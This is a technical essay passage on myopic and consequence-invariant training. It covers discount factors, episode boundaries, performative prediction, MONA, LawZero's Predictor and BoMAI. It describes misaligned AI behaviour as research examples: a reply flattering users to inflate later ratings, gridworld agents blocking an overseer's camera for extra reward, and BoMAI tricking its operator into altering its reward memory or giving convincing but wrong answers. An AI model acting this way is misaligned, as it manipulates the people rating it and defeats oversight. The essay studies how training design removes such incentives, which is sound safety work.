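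The left part, the myopic update, changes the values of states and holds their distribution fixed. The right part comes from differentiating the distribution. It pairs each reward with the scores of all earlier actions, so it contains exactly the cross-step terms.

### When does a reward count as immediate?

All of this assumes that an action's immediate reward doesn't already reflect the state the action leads to. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm instead attaches rewards to states and multiplies an action's score by the undiscounted reward of the next state. Their version for action-dependent rewards also credits each action with its own reward. In the game at zero discount, that version would compute $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, the true gradient, and the agent would learn to cooperate.

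A developer who sets a discount parameter to zero has to check which reward the code pairs with which action. If the point for cooperating arrived in the same step as the cooperation, even the usual myopic update would favour cooperating. It would also favour actions whose later effects an overseer judged to be good, if the reward included that judgement, as in the training method MONA.

### Influence without credit

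The myopic learner in the game still changes which states occur. Half of its steps follow cooperation at $p = 0.5$, but almost none do by the end of training. This shift lowers its average reward from −0.25 to −0.5, even though defecting always earns more in the current step.

The agent receives the point for cooperating one step later, whichever action it then takes. With a discount factor of zero, the point therefore acts like a baseline for that later action and never multiplies the score of the action that earned it.

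Here the learner at least finds the action with the higher immediate reward, but Nota and Thomas built an example at $\gamma = 0$ where even that fails. The policy's single parameter sets the same action probabilities in every state. One action earns 1 in the start state, and an agent that always takes it eventually collects a reward of 100. But in one later state the other action has a larger immediate advantage. The net update always favours that other action, so the agent ends up with the lowest possible return, both discounted and undiscounted. The myopic update sums immediate advantages over the states that the current policy visits, and following this sum need not lead to a policy that is good by any standard.

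Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed to a learner, and being pursued by it. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training; otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues an incentive if it behaves that way, but it may not pursue even a revealed incentive if the task is too hard or training is too short.

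The incentive to cooperate in the game exists at every discount factor, because cooperation raises average reward. It should be hidden at $\gamma = 0$, and the plain myopic learners in the experiments almost never acted on it. A more familiar hidden incentive is the incentive to fit the test set directly in supervised learning. Doing so would improve a model's score, so developers keep the test examples out of training.

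Hiding an incentive can be useful when designers can't list everything they want to prevent. For example, a news recommender could raise its click rate by changing readers' tastes in countless ways. If training gives no credit for later changes in readers, the recommender has no incentive to use any of these methods, and designers don't have to describe them in advance.

Krueger and colleagues caution that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't forbid the behaviour. Suppose that alarming articles get more clicks today and also make readers want more of them tomorrow. A myopic recommender would show them for today's clicks and change its readers anyway. It also has no incentive to keep readers' tastes as they are. Krueger and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

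### Predictions that change their own data

Supervised learning usually has no discount factor, yet the same omission occurs when a model's predictions affect its future data. Krueger and colleagues designed a small task to show this. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, or zero if the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5.

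The best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. A prediction just above 0.5 for the second number increases the current loss by about 0.25 and reduces the next loss by $\sigma^2$, so it lowers the total of the two losses whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. Gradient descent on the current loss doesn't account for the reduction in the next loss, so it moves the prediction back to 0.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this general situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020), but the idea is much older. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues note that sociologists speak of self-fulfilling prophecies and economists speak of reflexivity or the Lucas critique.

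Suppose an event happens with probability $0.3 + 0.5q$ after a forecaster publishes the probability $q$. The forecaster starts at $q = 0$ and repeatedly collects data, retrains to minimise squared error, and publishes a new forecast. Its forecasts rise to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and approach 0.6. At 0.6 the event happens 60% of the time, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces.

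A performatively optimal point has the lowest loss once we include the model's effect on the data. In this example, the expected squared error is

$$(0.3+0.5q)(1-q)^2 + (0.7-0.5q)\,q^2 = 0.3 - 0.1q$$

The average error is lowest at $q = 1$. The event then happens only 80% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but its average error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 0.6. Publishing 100% makes the event more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

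The derivative of the error splits into two parts, as it does for a policy. At $q = 0.6$, the part with the data held fixed is 0, and the part from the change in the data is −0.1. Repeated retraining stops where the fixed-data part is zero, and so does the myopic update. In the game, retraining on a fixed mix of states leads directly to $p = 0$, which is stable, while $p = 1$ is optimal. Which point is preferable depends on the task. The player earns half a point less per step at the stable point than at the optimal one, but the stable point is the only answer the forecaster can honestly give.

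### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero, an AI safety non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants a predictor with no incentive to exaggerate in this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Scientist AI, a system whose core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the dataset and a broad prior.

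The training must be consequence-invariant. The objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must contain no signal that favours a Predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. A training run can't add the results of its own deployment to its data, although a later run may include them as ordinary observations.

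The Predictor still has to model how its forecasts affect events, or they would be wrong wherever people act on them. It therefore learns to estimate how likely an event would be if the system published a forecast $q$. In the forecasting example, that probability is $0.3 + 0.5q$. Separate software, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that equals the probability it would produce, $q = 0.3 + 0.5q$, and publishes 0.6. Repeated retraining would reach the same stable point, but the system finds it without publishing the earlier forecasts. The Predictor receives no training signal from the published value.

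Some questions have several consistent values. If an event has a 90% chance after a forecast above one half and a 10% chance after any other forecast, then 0.9 and 0.1 are both consistent, with the same expected squared error. Choosing between them affects how likely the event is, and accuracy can't settle that choice. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the value that commits the least about the future. If the two chances were swapped, no value would be consistent, and the scaffold would publish one that is as close to consistent as possible.

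Fornasiere and colleagues say that the training signal must be "myopic", which resembles setting the discount factor to zero. In both cases, a system may influence the world, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Neither method penalises influence or is designed to prevent it.

Consequence-invariance, however, excludes more than a zero discount does. A learner with a zero discount still gets credit for the immediate result of its action. For example, a myopic recommender learns from the clicks on its own recommendations, and those clicks are consequences of its output. Consequence-invariant training rules out that signal too. It also covers the selection of saved models, whereas $\gamma = 0$ constrains only the update that contains it.

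The myopic update leaves out a nonzero $\nabla d$, but within one run of the Predictor's training this derivative is zero, because the dataset is fixed and its distribution doesn't depend on the parameters. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to shape the training data is absent during the run rather than hidden. The dependence can return between runs if later datasets record the effects of earlier predictions. The runs would then resemble repeated retraining, though no single run would reward a Predictor for its effect on the next run's data.

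The learner and the Predictor also differ in horizon. With a discount factor of zero, the learner values only immediate reward, while the Predictor should be able to forecast events years away, including the effects of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which they illustrate with a random walk. At each step, a position moves one unit left or right, and the chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once it is published. This means a Predictor could steer the position to a chosen point, such as +5, by forecasting 3/4 when the position is to the left of that point and 1/4 when it is to the right.

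The definition considers ways of relabelling the future, such as swapping left and right, that fix the past and preserve the prior. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it can't favour a Predictor that steers towards +5 over one that steers towards −5. A Predictor that itself has this symmetry can't steer towards +5 from both sides, but it could still steer towards 0, which the swap doesn't move. The protection the definition gives depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

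The proposal is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues call the formal requirement strong and hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal one for future work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating the hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem, and the published value depends on those answers. If the Predictor estimated $0.3 + 0.6q$ in the forecasting example, the scaffold would publish 0.75, but the event would happen 67.5% of the time.

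Removing the signal also doesn't determine what a model learns. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that many policies can minimise the loss on a historical dataset but behave differently on new questions. Some might take account of their influence on the world even though training never rewarded doing so.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors in the Predictor's estimates of risk, and they expect such coordinated errors to be rare among all the Predictors with a given training loss. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level, multiplied by a factor for how much training can concentrate on them. They expect this factor to be small mainly because of consequence-invariance. They argue that both the share and the factor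 are small, but they haven't measured either in a trained system.

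## What does the end of an episode cut off?

The update credits each action with all the rewards that follow it until the episode ends, but ignores rewards in the next episode. A discount factor of zero, by contrast, removes the credit for later effects at every step.

The separation is complete when three conditions hold:

- The return for each action adds up rewards from its own episode only.
- The critic, if there is one, gives the terminal state a value of zero.
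- The environment resets to a start state that doesn't depend on earlier actions.

The first two conditions concern the update. Without discounting, the update from many episodes is

$$\sum_i \sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t}) \sum_{k \ge t} r_{i,k}$$

where $i$ numbers the episodes, and $t$ and $k$ number the steps within each one. The score and the reward in each product come from the same episode, so no cross-step term links two episodes. A critic with a terminal value of zero adds no such term, because its estimates include no rewards from after the end.

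The third condition concerns the world. If the reset ignores earlier actions and the policy stays fixed, an action in episode $i$ is independent of a reward in a later episode $j$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})\,r_{j,k}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_{j,k}\big] = 0$$

because the average score is zero in every state. The missing terms would have averaged to zero anyway, so the update is the full gradient of total reward over all episodes. (Learning itself still links the episodes, since data from one change the policy that acts in the next, but a gradient at a fixed policy contains nothing about that.)

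### Influence and credit at the boundary

The third condition can fail while the first two hold. Take the game against one's own past, without discounting, and divide it into episodes of two steps. These are the expected products of score and reward for two episodes in a row:

| | Episode 1, first reward | Episode 1, second reward | Episode 2, first reward | Episode 2, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
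| **Episode 1, first score** | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Episode 1, second score** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| **Episode 2, first score** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Episode 2, second score** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The entry "0 or 1" is 0 if the environment resets the previous action to a fixed value, and 1 if the second episode starts from the agent's last action. An update that stops at the episode boundary omits this entry in both cases. The update adds −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for each episode, which sums to zero, so the agent's probability of cooperating doesn't change.

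Whether that is correct depends on the world. The boundary raises two separate questions: does the agent's influence cross it, and does credit cross it in the update? For the game, the four combinations are:

| | Credit stops | Credit crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence stops** | True reset. Update 0, actual effect 0 | Time limit with bootstrapping. Update 1, actual effect 0 |
| **Influence crosses** | Boundary in the bookkeeping only. Update 0, actual effect 1 | Returns that span episodes. Update 1, actual effect 1 |

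The "actual effect" is the derivative of reward per episode as the episodes really run.

Developers can easily end an episode at a point where the environment doesn't reset, without meaning to. They might treat each visit to a recommender as an episode, though each visit helps form the tastes the user brings to the next one. A coding agent might leave files on a disk that the next run reads. As with a zero discount, the learner then has no incentive to shape what it leaves behind or to leave it in good order.

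If the policy in the game can see which step of the episode it is on, it learns to cooperate on the first step and defect on the second, because the reward for cooperating on the last step would arrive after the episode ends. When each episode starts from a reset to "cooperated last step", this policy earns 0 and then 1/2, which is the best possible result. When the state persists between episodes, every episode starts after a defection, so the same policy earns −1 and then 1/2, whereas always cooperating would have earned 0.

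Longer episodes reduce the problem. With $T$ steps per episode, the update is $T/2 - 1$ and the actual effect with a persistent state is $T/2$. Only one action per episode loses its cross-step term here, though more would if actions had longer-lasting effects. At $T = 1$ the update is −1/2, the same as with a zero discount.

### Time limits

Many training environments stop after a fixed number of steps. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons for doing this, which call for different updates.

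Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a clock. No rewards come after the limit, so the final state should have a value of zero. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, because the same position can call for different actions early and late. In one example, a jump gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap, where it gets a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping.

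To an agent that cannot observe the time step, the end of an episode looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in the start state for all $T$ steps of each episode, it sees a termination from that state once every $T$ steps. If it always leaves the start state, it never sees a termination there.

In other tasks the limit is only a training device. Developers may want a robot that walks indefinitely, but reset it often so that it experiences a wider range of situations. Pardo and colleagues then recommend bootstrapping at the time limit. The target for the critic after a move to state $s'$ is

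$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

The last action before the cut-off now gets credit for the rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued. The critic can estimate those rewards because the agent reached similar states well before the cut-off in other episodes. In the game, the critic assigns "cooperated last step" a value 1 higher than "defected last step", which restores the missing entry in the table.

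The choice had large effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When a 300-step limit was part of the task, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end. With bootstrapping, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

This credit is for the continuation of the interrupted run, not for the next episode. Pardo and colleagues note that their agent never experiences a transition from one episode's last state to the next episode's first state. If the code did bootstrap from that first state, and episodes had a fixed length, then after a true reset the state's expected value would be the same whatever the agent had done, so it would cancel like a baseline. If anything persisted through the reset, the value would carry credit for it into the earlier episode.

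### Memory that outlasts an episode

Some developers let credit cross on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a language model up to three attempts at a task. The environment returns to the same initial state each time, but the model keeps a record of its earlier attempts and its written reflections on them. For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return is

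$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the usual return within the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a second discount factor that applies between attempts. Suppose that exploring lowers the reward of the first attempt by 0.2 and raises the expected reward of the second by 0.5. At the paper's default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6, the net gain from exploring is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is below 0.4, exploring produces a net loss.

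Their agents beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated web shop. Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to zero would remove the second term but leave the memory in place, so earlier attempts would still affect later ones.

Agents may keep exploring even when they get no credit for rewards in later episodes. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tested this on a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. The paper reports that agents with a cross-episode discount of zero went on exploring, with no appreciable loss of performance. Their choices started out random and became more deterministic as they gathered experience, so they explored without being rewarded for it.

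The word "episode" can therefore mislead. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period within which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions; the model can ignore later consequences without this penalty. A game of chess might not be an episode in this sense, even if people call it one. The three attempts in Jiang and colleagues' work form a single episode, because training rewards the first attempt for helping the third.

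CORAL, the agent in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), works through a long task in several "episodes" and carries its working memory from one to the next. Training credits every episode equally with the reward for the whole task, on the grounds that the early episodes prepare for the later ones and shouldn't count for less. Reinforcement learning raised CORAL's score only from 41.6% to 42.8%, and the researchers didn't test a finer division of credit, so it's unclear whether equal credit limited the gain. The design gives the agent no way to question a fact once it is in memory, so a mistake in one episode can persist through all the later ones.

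Memory can also link separate tasks. In *MemQ* (2026), the memories an agent retrieves for one task help produce the memories it uses later. The algorithm passes credit back along this chain, discounting by the number of links rather than by elapsed time. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) studies agents whose model stays frozen while their memory persists across resets, so their behaviour can change between episodes even though the policy's parameters do not.

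### Tokens, replies and conversations

Developers who train a language model have to choose whether a step is one token or one whole reply, and whether an episode is a single reply or a whole conversation.

Suppose a reply has two tokens and earns a single final reward of 1 if both are right, and 0 otherwise. The model gets each token right with probability 0.5, so the average reward is 0.25, which serves as the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. Here that is the reward minus 0.25, in the third column:

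| First token | Second token | Same credit for both | Separate credit, first | Separate credit, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the first token was right, but the shared credit makes it less likely. The update is wrong for that one sample but correct when averaged over all four replies. The score for the first token is 2 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, so the products of score and credit are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5, which is the exact derivative of the chance of success, $p_1p_2$, with respect to $p_1$.

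So giving every token the final reward counts the full effect of early tokens on later states, but it also adds a lot of noise, which gets worse as episodes get longer. Zhang cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. At that length, a wrong tool call on the third turn brings the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it.

The last two columns of the table reduce the noise with a critic. After a right first token the chance of success is 0.5, and after a wrong one it is 0. Each token's credit is the change in this value, plus any reward that arrives. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, use this method for agents that act over many turns, with one credit per action:

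$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the first value is set to the baseline and the terminal value to zero, the intermediate values cancel, as in the performance difference lemma. The total credit for the episode is then always its reward minus the baseline, even if the critic's intermediate values are wrong. These errors can still give the credit to the wrong actions.

The method beat a matched baseline by 2.2 percentage points on household tasks, 2.4 on web shopping and 4.2 on science experiments, which had the longest horizon. It needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment because it estimates the values by restarting from intermediate points. A baseline given the same amount of computation still ended training with lower rewards.

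How much text counts as one step matters most when the discount factor is small. With one token per step and a discount factor of zero, the first token in the example gets no credit, because the reward arrives with the second. If the whole reply is one step, the reward is immediate, and both tokens get credit because the reply's log-probability is the sum of theirs. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a single-turn task then becomes a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision and no later states, while a task with several turns remains sequential.

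*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each reply as a step and notes that two concurrent projects found turn-level PPO usually performed better on long tasks. *VETTA* (2026) combines one value estimate for whole replies with another for the tokens inside them.

The choice of episode determines whether a reply gets credit for the ratings of later replies. Suppose a user rates every reply from an assistant, and flattery in the first reply makes the later ratings more generous. If the episode is the whole conversation, training credits the first reply with all of the ratings. If each reply is its own episode, training credits it with only the first rating, even though the flattery still raises the later ones. Drawing every prompt from a fixed dataset would remove the influence itself, because no reply could change the next prompt.

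*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for short-sighted training, defines a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could react to, such as the answer to one web request. Short-sighted training does nothing about a harmful plan that fits inside a single step, so the paper recommends steps safely smaller than an agent would need to do unacceptable harm.

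### Windows of M steps

A window credits each action with the rewards at its own step and the next $M-1$ steps, which is a compromise between crediting only the immediate reward and crediting the whole episode. Setting $M = 1$ gives the myopic update. (The formula in *MONA* sums one more reward than this, although in the paper's experiments the myopic case has a horizon of 1.) Unlike a discount factor below 1, a window can count nearby rewards in full, and it gives no direct credit for rewards after it ends.

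The window moves with the agent, so it has no fixed boundary. In the game, a two-step window gives every action both its −0.5 and its 1, which produces the true gradient. Cutting the same run into two-step episodes gave an update of zero, because every second action lost its cross-step term. The two methods are easy to confuse in code. For instance, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) limits the horizon by repacking recorded runs into short sub-episodes, so its boundaries come from how the data is divided.

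Rewards beyond the window can still affect what an action earns. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when $M > 1$, these rewards influence how the agent acts at later steps, and those later actions affect the rewards inside the earlier window. They consider this effect hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimising for the distant rewards directly.

In an example with three steps and $M = 2$, the agent can pick up a tool at the first step, for a reward of −0.1. At the second step it can open a box, for a reward of −0.3 without the tool or 0 with it. Opening the box gives a reward of 1 at the third step. That reward falls within the second action's window, so the agent learns to open the box. The first action's window ends at the second step, but because the agent will open the box, having the tool avoids the −0.3 within that window, and picking it up gains 0.2 overall. Without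 the third-step reward, an agent that had no tool would leave the box shut, and picking up the tool would only lose 0.1. The third-step reward therefore affects the first choice, even though it never multiplies the first action's score.

With $M = 1$ this can't happen, because no action's credit depends on what the agent does next. In a small gridworld where the agent could block a camera to collect extra reward, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents trained with longer horizons blocked the camera more often but also tended to perform better.

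### An episode inside a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use the end of an episode as a safety measure. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, chooses actions to maximise its expected reward in the current episode only. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text on a screen and types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

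If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for each remaining step. Rewards are never negative, so ending early can't increase the total. All the agent's rewards for that episode are fixed before anything it wrote can affect the outside world, so power outside the room can't help it earn them.

The agent's influence extends past the end of the episode. After leaving the room, the operator may act on what the agent wrote, which can change the world before the next episode. Cohen and colleagues include this path in their causal diagram. Their argument requires isolation during the episode, so that no effect can leave the room and come back as reward before the episode ends. They assume a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, a computer with no outside connection and a formally verified operating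 system, and no tampering with the machine.

The agent's beliefs have to match this arrangement too. BoMAI plans with a learned model of the world, and its past data fit a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Under that model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process after leaving the room that alters the memory. To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues penalise those that need a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world and the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone. From this, they prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with models in which outside events can't affect its current rewards.

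The proof covers the agent's behaviour in the long run and doesn't establish how soon it becomes safe. It also doesn't address the incentives inside the room, so BoMAI can still gain by giving the operator an answer that is convincing but wrong. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run. Cohen and colleagues support the memory assumption with a review of agents on a public leaderboard, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments.

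## How can a learner with zero discount still learn to shape future states?

A discount factor of zero removes later rewards from the policy update, and an episode boundary removes the rewards that come after it. But training also involves a critic, parameters shared across many decisions, stored estimates of each action's value, and often a process that compares several learners and keeps the best. Any of these can lead an agent to favour actions that bring reward only later.

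### Critics that carry the future

An update can use a single observed reward and still credit an action with everything that follows. Many algorithms estimate an action's advantage from that reward and the critic's values for the states before and after the action:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ stands in for all later rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these one-step terms into a family of estimates:

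$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later values all cancel, and the estimate is the discounted sum of observed rewards minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is $\delta_t$, which includes only one observed reward.

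It would be easy to mistake $\lambda = 0$ for a myopic setting. In the game against one's own past, a critic that sees the previous action gives "cooperated last step" a value 1 higher than "defected last step". The advantage estimates for the two actions then differ on average as follows:

| $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Advantage estimate | Cooperate minus defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1 | $r_t + 0.9\,r_{t+1} + \dots - V(s_t)$ | 0.4 |
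| **0.9** | 0 | $r_t + 0.9\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ | 0.4 |
| **0** | any | $r_t - V(s_t)$ | −0.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent learns to cooperate with either value of $\lambda$. At $\gamma = 0$ it learns to defect, and $\lambda$ makes no difference because the formula multiplies it by $\gamma$.

Schulman and colleagues treat $\delta_t$ as a modified reward, equal to the ordinary reward plus the change in the critic's value. This makes $\lambda$ an extra discount on the modified rewards. Setting $\lambda$ to zero discards all but the first, which already includes the value of the next state. If the goal is undiscounted reward, a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is, while a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

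An inaccurate critic can also remove the credit an action should get for its effect on future states. Suppose the critic in the game can't see the previous action and so gives both states the same value. The gap between cooperating and defecting becomes $\gamma\lambda - \tfrac12$, which is −0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent learns to cooperate only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.56, because the observed rewards then make up for the critic's error.

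A developer who wants a myopic update therefore has to check whether the next state's value multiplies the action's score. The discount factor used to train the critic doesn't determine this. If the update uses $r_t - V(s_t)$, the critic is only a baseline, even if it was trained with a discount factor of 0.99. A critic trained with a discount factor of zero predicts only the immediate reward in each state, but an update that contains $0.9\,V(s_{t+1})$ still credits each action with the next step's reward, which is enough to produce cooperation in the game.

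### One parameter for two decisions

In the two-step example, where only "up, up" earns a reward, the myopic update raises the probability of the second "up" and leaves the first alone. This is because each state has its own parameter. If one parameter $p$ sets the probability of up in both states, the average update is

$$\underbrace{1 \times 0}_{\text{first state}} + \underbrace{p \times 1}_{\text{second state}} = p$$

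Neither action earns anything immediately in the first state. The agent reaches the second state with probability $p$, and up earns 1 more than down there. The update is $p$, half the true gradient of $2p$, but it has the right sign. The probability of up starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 in both states, so performance also rises towards 1 instead of stopping at 0.5, as it does with separate parameters.

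The first "up" gets no credit for the later reward. It becomes more likely because the same parameter also controls the second "up", which earns an immediate reward. Whether this helps depends on which actions share the parameter. Suppose the reward instead requires "up" and then "down". Performance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, but the myopic update is $-p$ because "down" is the better action in the second state. An agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ therefore chooses "up" less and less often in both states, until it almost never reaches the second.

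A neural network shares parameters across all its inputs, so a myopic update to one decision generally changes others, but these changes don't always increase long-run reward. In the game against one's own past, one parameter sets the policy in both states, and the myopic learner still defects because defecting gives a higher immediate reward in each.

### Value estimates from different times

A Q-learner stores an estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes acts at random to test the alternatives. Krueger and colleagues had one play the game with a discount factor of zero, so each estimate was the average immediate reward the action had earned so far. It chose one action in ten at random. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

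This is surprising, since defecting always earns half a point more. Krueger and colleagues attribute it to the correlation between successive actions: an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated. They don't work out the size of the effect, but it follows from the rewards. If a random action is equally likely to be either one, the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time. The average rewards are then:

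| | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| **While cooperation is usual** | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| **While defection is usual** | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in each row. But the agent updates only the estimate for the action it takes, so its two estimates can come from different rows. If the estimate for cooperating comes mostly from periods of cooperation and the estimate for defecting comes mostly from periods of defection, the first is near −0.05 and the second is near −0.45, so cooperating looks better by 0.4.

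Random defections gradually correct the error, because most of them follow cooperation and earn ½. The estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, and the agent starts to defect. After the first defection, each one follows another and earns −½, so the estimate for defecting soon drops again. The estimate for cooperating has barely changed, because the agent has hardly cooperated in the meantime, so the agent goes back to cooperating.

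In the runs with lasting cooperation, both estimates stayed near −0.07. We can check this against the agent's behaviour. If both actions earn −0.07 on average, so does the agent as a whole. Average reward in this game is $(c-1)/2$, where $c$ is the share of steps on which the agent cooperates, so $c$ must be 0.86, which is within the observed range. The same figures imply that 57% of defections followed another defection, while only 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection. Under a fixed policy, the two percentages would be equal.

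The result was fragile. Krueger and colleagues started the agent in "cooperated last step" and gave it one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −½. It always learned to defect without this kind of start, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs, including the original five, ended with the agent mostly cooperating. The cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they didn't prove that it lasts forever.

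Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove limits on which policies learners like this can settle on. They study environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. One is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone else has predicted. Its rewards are the game's rewards multiplied by 10, with 10 then added. If a learner's estimates become accurate and its random actions die out, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that policy. Here that policy is always defecting, so a learner that keeps returning to cooperation hasn't settled on any policy.

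The two theorems also rule out a lasting mixture here, such as 86% cooperation. A mixture can last only if each of its actions would earn the same reward when always taken, but always cooperating earns more than always defecting. Neither theorem strictly covers the learner in the experiment, because it never stopped taking some actions at random.

Economists have found a similar problem in competing pricing programs. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, report that programs with no weight on future profits can end up charging close to monopoly prices if each learns only from the price it chose. Prices are competitive if each program also works out what it would have earned at the other prices it could have charged. The same change would fix the Q-learner in the game, since defecting would have earned half a point more in every state.

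Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two Q-learners keep each other in the trap. In their game, each player may put two dollars into a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 before an equal split. When one player stops contributing, the other soon follows, and both find that defecting now pays badly. Their estimates for cooperating still come from better times, so they return to it. Mostly cooperative play can last if the proportion of random actions is below

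$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is about 18% at $g = 1.2$ and 67% at $g = 1.8$. The discount factor doesn't appear in this formula, so the trap doesn't require learners that value the future. The proof assumes very small, frequent updates and players that start with identical estimates.

Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that, with updates of a fixed size, the cooperation eventually ends if the learners keep exploring. The time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, and they cite simulations in which cooperation doesn't survive at small discount factors. A zero discount should therefore shorten the cooperation, although the near-monopoly prices that Asker and colleagues found suggest that it can still last long enough to matter. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) find in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*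 that cooperation between learners without memory disappears when they change their prices at independent times.

### Selection by an outer loop

Developers often train several versions of a learner, compare the results and continue with the best. The training of each learner is then an inner loop, and the selection is an outer loop. The main example in Krueger and colleagues is population-based training, or PBT, which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of $T$ steps, it does three things:

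- It scores each learner.
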